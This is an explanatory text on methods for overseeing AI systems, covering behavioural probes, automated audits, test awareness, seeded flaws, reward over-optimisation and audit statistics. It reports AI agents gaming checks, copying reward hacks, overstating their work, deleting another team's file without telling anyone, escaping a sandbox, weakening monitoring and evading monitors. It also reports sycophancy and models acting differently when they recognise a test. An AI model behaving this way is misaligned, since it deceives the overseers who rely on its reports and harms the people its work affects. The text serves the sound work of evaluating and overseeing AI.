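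Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. The training rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes, consistency across those questions and related ones without known outcomes, and staying close to the original forecasts. The revisions improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3 per cent and reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent. Without access to the reasoning, the small model improved the Brier score by only 2.7 per cent. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency when asked to reconcile the forecasts, but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse.

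## Testing behaviour with constructed cases

A system can give consistent and mostly correct answers for the wrong reason. A pedestrian detector that responds partly to zebra crossings would do well on ordinary street scenes, where people and crossings often appear together, and mirroring the images would not expose the problem. To find out what the detector responds to, an overseer needs behavioural probes, in this case scenes that contain only people or only crossings.

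### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by texture, such as fur or skin. Classifiers of the time named objects in ordinary photographs very accurately, but a photograph of a cat can't show which feature they relied on, because it has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. The researchers therefore used a program that repaints one image in the texture of another to make pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The answer "cat" indicates reliance on shape, and "elephant" indicates reliance on texture.

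Some test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one matching the shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, did so 22 per cent of the time. Retraining it on images with randomly swapped textures raised the figure to 81 per cent, and a much larger Google model, ViT-22B, reached 87 per cent in 2023. The preference for texture therefore depended on the model and its training data, so overseers need to repeat a test on each new model.

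These percentages leave out every answer that named neither object. If a model labels 20 of 100 pictures "cat", 5 "elephant" and 75 something else, it scores 80 per cent for shape although it failed to recognise either object in most of them. A report should give both the shape score and the share of answers that named either object.

### Four steps

An overseer can test the pedestrian detector in the same way:

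1. **State two explanations of its good performance.** It responds to people, or it responds to crossings.
2. **Build cases on which they part.** Edit street scenes to remove the crossing but keep the pedestrian, and the reverse.
3. **Fix the reading of each result beforehand.** For example, decide that a fall of more than 5 points in detections without the crossing will count as reliance on crossings. People who choose the threshold afterwards can fit it to the answer they wanted.
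4. **Add control cases.** Erase an equally large patch of plain road from other scenes, to see whether the editing itself confuses the detector.

Geirhos and colleagues used a different control. They built their pictures only from images that every classifier in the comparison had named correctly, so a failure to answer "cat" could not mean that a classifier was unable to recognise cats.

Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian in these shares of the scenes:

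| | Zebra crossing | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian** | 97% | 71% |
| **No pedestrian** | 18% | 2% |

Both explanations are partly right. Adding a person raises the rate by 69 to 79 points, so the detector mainly responds to people. But removing the crossing lowers the rate by 26 points. If erasing plain road lowers it by 4 points, about 22 of the 26 come from the crossing, and the detector will miss many people who cross elsewhere.

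### Changing one detail of a judgement

The same method works when nobody can specify the right verdict. An overseer takes a legal brief, changes only the author's name, the user's stated opinion, the length or the confidence of the tone, and measures how often the system's verdict changes.

Suppose an AI reviewer assesses 200 briefs twice. In the first version the user remarks that the brief seems strong, and in the second that it seems weak. The reviewer calls 130 briefs sound in the first version and 90 in the second, with 46 going from sound to unsound and 6 going the other way. As a control, the overseer runs one version twice, and 12 verdicts change, 6 in each direction. Random variation can therefore account for about 6 changes in each direction, so the user's remark shifted the verdict on about 40 briefs, or 20 per cent.

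The edit must not change anything that bears on the right verdict. Changing an author's name usually meets this requirement, although a name can suggest sex, age and nationality together, so a different verdict doesn't show which of them mattered. Changing a user's opinion is harder, because an experienced lawyer's doubts are some evidence that a brief is weak. To avoid this, the overseer can attribute the opinion to someone with no legal knowledge. Making a text longer or more confident often changes its claims too, so a second person should compare the versions.

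Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is an obvious target for such tests. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that AI assistants frequently gave inaccurate answers that appealed to users. Human feedback in training contributed to this.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used single edits to study a related influence, the approval that other agents' work receives. It reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Reward hacking here means cheating to pass the check. An agent might copy a teammate's cheat because it had succeeded, or simply because the agent had seen it.

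To separate these explanations, some experiments changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". Approval therefore made copying more likely but was not necessary for it.

When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because 33 per cent of agents in another condition cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. A comparison on a new problem is more informative. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

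### Automated audits

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have AI models do it. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this purpose, in October 2025. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to test. An auditor model turns it into a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's background instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript.

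Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a seed about a user at the start of a manic episode. Playing the user, the auditor might write that it has been awake for two days and wants to empty its savings tonight and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point, which removes the abandoned branch from the target's memory but not the auditor's. The auditor can then try a milder version, such as a request for help with a spontaneous road trip.

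Going back to try another version makes it easier to find failures but harder to estimate how common they are. If the target had a 5 per cent chance of going along with each version, an auditor that tried ten would succeed at least once about 40 per cent of the time, while a real user might ask only once.

Researchers can also use Petri to vary one factor at a time. In Anthropic's early tests, some models working as agents in fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing that they found in the files. Removing the instruction that gave the agent freedom to act lowered the score for this behaviour to or near its lowest level in all seven models. For GPT-5, it fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In control cases where the "wrongdoing" was harmless, models sometimes still tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. They may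 therefore have been following a familiar plot rather than weighing the harm.

#### Checking the scores

Petri's judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy and deception, and cites numbered messages as evidence. It also scores the audit itself, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario and how realistic the scenario looked. Meridian Labs advises researchers to check the audit scores before trusting the others.

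A judge that misreads the target may misread the audit too, so researchers also need outside evidence. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found that a related tool's scores correlated strongly with labels that people had assigned by hand. The tool also reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. In Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteur models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the saboteurs were overt, so the result provides little evidence about covert ones. A larger test set, AuditBench, contains 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours.

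Even accurate scores are meaningful only relative to the set of scenarios used. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors ran 181 scenarios on each target and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target for each quality. Anthropic notes that the absolute values depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. For example, adding 181 scenarios with no opportunity to deceive anyone would roughly halve every model's deception score.

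### What a cheating rate says about real use

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

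The gap between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps may be. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 per cent, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different behaviour. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets the same 4 per cent score as a model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario.

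Both figures measure how often an agent cheats in scenarios that contain an opportunity to cheat. Many real tasks may not contain one, so neither figure is the share of real tasks on which an agent will cheat. If q is the share of real tasks with a comparable opportunity and r is the rate at which the agent takes it, the agent will cheat on a share q × r of real tasks. If q were 2 per cent, the worst model would cheat on about 1.3 per cent of real tasks and the best on about one in 6,000. Nobody knows q in general, and it varies between workplaces, such as a bank and a games studio.

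The rate r also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Explicit warnings cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning, though with 23 tasks per model, some of those increases may be due to chance.

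Studying real sessions avoids having to guess q. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used AI judges to look for two faults in 8,600 sessions with coding agents: weakening the monitoring or review of the agent's work without permission, and overstating the work's success. In a public collection of sessions, severe cases occurred at rates of 1.9 and 1.8 per cent respectively. In the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. A rate from one group of users can therefore be badly wrong for another. The comparison doesn't show why the rates differ, because the two groups may have used different models for different work.

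Gray Swan's figures are therefore most useful for choosing between models and for finding situations to guard against. Bad behaviour in a test can also do damage outside it. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### When a model recognises the test

The main objection to constructed cases is that a model may recognise them and behave better than it would in use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic and two outside organisations found signs of this in a 2025 model. Training can make recognition more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares early and late versions of a model from one training run. Signs that the model suspected a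 test rose from 2 per cent in the early version to 20.6 per cent in the late one.

How much test recognition distorts the results depends on how often it happens. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at its normal rate otherwise. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, an observed misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent implies a true rate of 1.25 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent, the same observed rate implies a true rate of 20 per cent. Researchers usually count only the cases in which a model mentions the test in its reasoning or its reply, so the recognition rate may be higher than they think.

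The usual way to make tests harder for models to recognise is to make them more realistic. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the target sees them. The median reduction in how often Claude models said they were being tested was 47.3 per cent with both changes, 21.7 per cent with the rewriting alone and 37.2 per cent with the classifier alone. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to have fallen too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

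Test designers can avoid some clues that a scenario is a test, such as inconsistent tool results, but other clues are essential to the scenario. A test of whether a model misuses unusual authority, for example, has to give it unusual authority. When scenarios were made more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. This may not be an improvement, because Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably overlooked the opportunity, which now appeared later and among routine material. A probe therefore needs to check that the model noticed the opportunity to misbehave.

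Another approach is to build tests from the materials of real work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real background instructions, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real sessions rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps the models' recognition of tests had not been suppressing much cheating, or perhaps the audits were still too artificial to reveal it. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish that runs the target model inside the same software as in real use.

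A model may do well on tests because it behaves well in general, or because it behaves well when it recognises a test. Anthropic tried to separate these explanations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity, in this case the activity associated with recognising tests. Hua discusses these experiments on the AI Alignment Forum. An increase in misbehaviour after steering supports the second explanation, but steering can also disrupt a model in other ways, so the control is to steer something unrelated by the same amount.

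Real sessions avoid most of this problem, but they contain only the situations that happen to arise. An overseer can't responsibly wait for a real session to show what a model would do with access to a company's payroll.

### Testing the overseers

An overseer can also use constructed cases to test reviewers, by planting flaws in the work that they check. Software engineers call this error seeding. Suppose someone plants 50 flaws in a batch of medical summaries, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 24 natural flaws that nobody planted. The reviewers caught 80 per cent of the planted flaws. If they caught the same share of the natural ones, the total number of natural flaws is

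24 / 0.8 = 30,

so about 6 remain. Chance makes this uncertain. With 40 successes in 50, the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent, which gives a total of 27 to 36 even before allowing for luck in finding the natural flaws.

Planted and natural flaws are often not equally easy to find, which is the larger source of uncertainty. People tend to plant flaws they can describe and insert quickly, such as a wrong dose, and an inserted sentence may clash with the text around it. The natural flaws that reach a reviewer are those the writer and any earlier checks missed. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of natural flaws, the 24 they found are out of 60, and 36 remain instead of 6.

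Separating the flaws by type removes part of the error:

| Type of flaw | Planted | Planted and found | Natural and found | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 30 | 29 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing remark | 20 | 11 | 18 | 33 |
| **All** | 50 | 40 | 24 | **39** |

The reviewers and their results are the same as before, but the estimate of missed flaws rises from 6 to 15. The single catch rate was too high because most of the planted flaws were wrong figures, while most of the natural ones were omissions.

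The best flaws to plant are natural ones that reviewers once missed and someone discovered later, for instance after a patient complained. The overseer can recreate them in new summaries and afterwards ask a few reviewers to guess which flaws were planted. If they can tell, the planted flaws were too artificial. The batch also needs sound summaries, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch all 50 flaws. Someone must keep a list of the planted flaws and remove them from the summaries before these reach a clinic.

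If the system under review might deliberately hide its mistakes, flaws from honest work are too easy a test for the reviewers. The planted cases should come from people or models trying to get past them. SLEIGHT-Bench, which Anthropic published in May 2026, tests AI monitors this way, using records of agents' actions that exploit the monitors' blind spots.

The calculation fails for a type of flaw if reviewers find none of the planted examples and no natural ones, because the estimate is then zero divided by zero. The summaries could contain no such flaws or hundreds, and the overseer needs a different reviewer or a different method to find out.

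## What training against the judge does to the judgement

Overseers normally validate a judge, whether a person or a model, on outputs that were not selected for scoring well with that judge. Training a system on the judge's scores, or using them to pick the system's best outputs, makes both deserved and mistaken high scores more common. Because of this effect, known as optimisation pressure, a judge that did well in validation can still fail in use.

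### Picking the best of a hundred

The simplest way to apply optimisation pressure is to have a system write n outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Suppose that

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This judge is fairly good on ordinary outputs. Given two at random, it prefers the better one 75 per cent of the time.

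The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that expected score, and the expected quality is only about 1.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that quality's share of the gain is its variance divided by the variance of the score. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, quality's share would be a fifth.

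Selection still helps here. The chosen output is much better than average, though only half as far above average as its score suggests. Choosing from more outputs would improve it further.

### Rare, large errors

Selection can do harm when a few errors are very large. A second judge might score 99 per cent of outputs perfectly but add 10 points to each of the rest, perhaps because they contain an impressive invented citation. This judge would pick the better of two random outputs 99 per cent of the time. But a random batch of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one output with an inflated score, and one of these will almost certainly score highest, however bad it is.

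| Judge | Right on random pairs | Quality of best of 20 | Quality of best of 100 | Quality of best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate errors on every output | 75% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| A large error on 1 output in 100 | 99% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The second judge is more accurate on ordinary outputs but worse at choosing among 100 outputs, and its choice among 200 is worse still. When a judge's errors have a heavier tail than quality does, meaning that extreme values are more common, an extremely high score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality.

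*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal fades very slowly as selection gets stricter, but when errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, the correlation can become negative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. The kind of effect stays the same when the errors and the goal both have light tails, but they give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which further optimisation does harm.

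An overseer rarely knows how heavy the tail is. A validation set of 100 random outputs would miss the second judge's flaw 37 per cent of the time.

### Reward models and human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this pressure to a learned judge. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes a language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The team trained other reward models on most of these labels, then optimised language models against the new reward models and treated the large model's score as the truth.

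The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain closely followed the formula

true gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The team proposed the formula after choosing among up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

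Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues think it happened mainly because optimisation led to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced the problem.

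That experiment treats the labels as correct, so it can't show what happens when people judge wrongly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people who had 3 minutes to judge an answer about a long story or 10 minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 points for story answers and 18 points for programs.

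This is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the experiment had serious flaws. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the reward model never saw the story, and that the language model usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. When they supplied the full story and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

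They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original result may still apply when a judge lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, since training can then reward only how convincing an answer sounds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A clearer case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened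 the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update had done well in most checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
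| A specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test of this update probably measured part of what the training had rewarded. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the test results but more independent of the training. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

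*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this kind of training makes sycophancy worse. Best-of-n makes any trait more common if outputs with that trait tend to rank higher. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and these answers score on average half a standard deviation higher than the rest. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has about a 46 per cent chance of endorsing the mistake. A small preference among raters can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. The effect is negligible if the original model almost never endorses the mistake.

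### Training on rubrics

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models on rubrics, with an AI judge checking each criterion. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. Models trained on these rubrics scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, the set of health questions with physicians' criteria, than models trained on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10.

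GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of that gain may come from tailoring answers to this particular judge. But at least part of the improvement was real, because scores also rose by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that does not reward persuasiveness.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models that was not used in training also graded the answers. On medical answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 per cent.

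At regular checkpoints, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during medical training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Often the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, an answer might name a drug but not its dose when the rubric asked for both.

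Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to prevent such exploitation by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always pay off. The table gives a stronger outside judge's scores for their largest model, with and without this change:

| Training | Best score at any checkpoint | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
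| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have given a score 10 points above the late average with dropout.

The models in these experiments were small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Evidence about frontier models is more anecdotal. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which predate the current generation, on work that was hard to check. The models' ability to make work look good seemed to be improving faster than their ability to do good work. Their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers, even ones told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. The researcher suspects the main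 cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training, but personal experience can't establish that.

### Keeping some judges out of training

The training score can't show when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the final checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. An overseer needs evidence that the training did not use:

1. Before training, set aside some judges, some secret reference cases and some behavioural probes, such as a test for sycophancy.
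2. At regular intervals, have the training judge and the withheld judge score the same outputs, and plot both scores.
3. If the training score keeps rising while the withheld score levels off or falls, stop and return to the checkpoint where the withheld score was highest.
4. Renew the withheld set before the next round of training.

Yang and colleagues did the second step every 20 training steps. Their withheld judge cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, but it graded far fewer outputs. In the medical run, both scores rose until about step 240. The withheld judge's score then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent.

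The direction of the two curves matters more than the size of the gap between them. A withheld judge that is simply stricter will give lower scores throughout, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The overseer should use the same version of the withheld judge throughout, since a change of model could itself change the scores. A small fall may be due to chance, so a larger or repeated one is worth waiting for.

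The withheld set needs renewing because choosing a checkpoint by its score on that set also optimises against it. Suppose 30 checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. The overseer should therefore measure the final model on cases not used to choose it.

It also helps to periodically collect new human judgements and train a new reward model on them, as Gao and colleagues recommend. They calculate that this reduces the errors the reward model makes as outputs become unfamiliar, but not the tendency to select outputs that it overrates by chance.

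More labels also allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons and K, the square of Gao and colleagues' d, limits how far training may move the model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula fitted their experiments closely, although a large reward model again took the place of people.

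An overseer can test the whole procedure on a judge with a known flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to identify when a model began to exploit them. If the withheld judge misses a planted bias in a trial run, it may also miss a natural one.

### Flaws that all the judges share

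A withheld judge reveals only errors that it doesn't share with the training judge. Suppose the training score is the sum of quality, an error that both judges make, and an error that only the training judge makes, all independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 outputs raises the training score by about 4.3 units on average, a third of it from each part. The withheld judge's score rises by about 2.9 units, so two-thirds of the gain appears to be real, although only one-third is quality. If the training judge made only the shared error, the two scores would rise by the same amount, but half of the gain would still be error.

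Mahmoud and colleagues found an example of this when they used the stronger training judge. Its score and that of the three-model panel rose together because both applied the same rubrics. In direct comparisons using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete, but 2.9 points less concise and 0.9 points less factually correct.

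The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material. The evidence is only correlational, and the judges without rubrics were also AI models, which may have undervalued long answers. A blind comparison by physicians would help settle which verdict was right.

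Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *RubricArmor (2026)* describes a method for repairing rubrics before training, but the method can fix only the defects it finds. An overseer should also withhold a different kind of evidence from training. If both the training judge and the withheld judge overlook omissions in medical summaries, their scores will rise together however much the summaries leave out. To detect omissions, the overseer can take visits in which the patient made an important remark, have each checkpoint summarise them, and count how many summaries include the remark.

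## Combining the methods and estimating what they miss

Every method of oversight misses some errors, so an overseer should combine methods that miss different ones and then estimate how many errors still get through. Suppose a legal model and the lawyers who check it all believe that a repealed statute is still in force. The lawyers' labels will contain the mistake, their ratings will agree with one another, and the model's answers will be consistent, so none of these checks will reveal the error. But someone who looks up the statute will see that it was repealed.

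| Source of evidence | What it needs | What it catches | What it cannot catch | Main cost | If the system is better than its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference dataset | People who can settle the right answers | Errors on the kinds of case it contains | Errors that all the labellers share, and cases nobody collected | Expert time for every label | Fails, because the system's better answers count as errors |
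| Disagreement among raters | Several independent ratings per case | Slips, unclear instructions, contested cases | Errors that all the raters share | Two or more ratings per case | Weakens, because raters may agree on a wrong verdict |
| Consistency checks | A relation that right answers must satisfy | Contradictions | Errors that are perfectly consistent | Low, apart from inspecting false alarms | Still works wherever people understand the relation |
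| Behavioural probes | Rival explanations, and cases that separate them | Reliance on the wrong feature | Causes that nobody thought to test | Time to design the cases | Works in part, but the system may recognise the test |

Consistency checks hold up best against a very capable system, but they miss any error that doesn't lead to a contradiction. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often such errors are missed when one model checks another. They gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. A model contradicts itself if it accepts both claims, but not if it accepts only the false one.

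When both models in a pair accepted a false claim, both also accepted its true opposite in 30 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. This contradiction exposed the shared error. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true opposite, so its answers were wrong but consistent. The researchers corrected these figures for the models' tendency to say yes.

### Auditing what the judge lets through

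Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 legal drafts, and 2 per cent of them have a serious flaw, such as omitting a damaging authority. An AI judge catches 80 per cent of the flawed drafts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| **All** | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Lawyers then read the 1,140 flagged drafts. Only one in seven has a flaw, so most are false alarms, and the lawyers may grow careless. If they catch 90 per cent of the flawed drafts they read, they miss 16, in addition to the 40 that the judge missed.

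The overseer doesn't know that the judge missed 40. To estimate the number, lawyers can audit a random sample of the unflagged drafts. This table shows typical results:

| Size of random audit | Flaws found | Estimated flaws missed | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 drafts | 2 | 35 | 4 to 127 |
| 2,000 drafts | 9 | 40 | 18 to 75 |

An audit of 500 drafts would provide little information about how many flaws were missed. It would find no flaws about one time in ten, and even that result would be compatible with about 53 missed flaws. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) had the same problem with code. When it used a small number of labels for direct sampling, it found no failures for most of the rates it was trying to estimate.

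#### Targeting the audit

The overseer can find more flaws by sampling more heavily from the drafts most likely to have them. Suppose the judge also scores each draft, and the 860 unflagged drafts closest to its threshold contain 30 of the 40 missed flaws. An audit of 250 drafts from this group and 250 from the other 8,000 would find about nine flaws instead of two. If the first sample contains nine flaws and the second none, scaling each result up to the size of its group gives an estimate of 9/250 × 860, or about 31 missed flaws.

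Targeting is less useful for ruling out a large number of missed flaws. Even if lawyers find no flaws in 250 of the 8,000 drafts, those 8,000 could still contain up to about 96. If the aim is to fix drafts rather than estimate a rate, lawyers could read all 860 near misses, which would leave about 10 flaws among the rest.

Dividing the human labels poorly between groups can also make the estimate worse. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when each group was sampled in proportion to its size. The equal split did worse because it put too many labels on groups that contained few answers. The method uses the model's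 confidence only to sort the answers, so the confidence didn't have to be accurate.

#### Comparing the audit with planted flaws

Planted flaws provide a second estimate. If the judge catches 40 of 50 planted flaws, its true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. If the lawyers have confirmed all 160 flaws among the flagged drafts, the total is then between 180 and 239, so the judge missed between 20 and 79.

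That range is narrower than the one from the 500-draft audit, but it is too low if the planted flaws were easier to spot than natural ones. The audit can reveal this. If it found ten flaws in the 500 drafts, that would imply the judge missed at least 85 or so in total, and that the planted flaws were probably too easy to spot.

### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

Sometimes an overseer wants to know only how often a system fails. People's labels give an estimate that is right on average but imprecise, because there are few of them. An AI judge can assess every case, but its average may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Let f be the judge's verdict on a case and Y the human label. The judge assesses N cases without human labels, and both assess n others. The estimate is

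(1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ (f(X_i) − Y_i).

The first term is the judge's average over the large set. The second is the average amount by which the judge exceeds the human label on the small set, and subtracting it removes the bias. The 95 per cent interval extends

1.96 × √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N)

on either side, where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the judge's error and σ²_f the variance of its verdicts.

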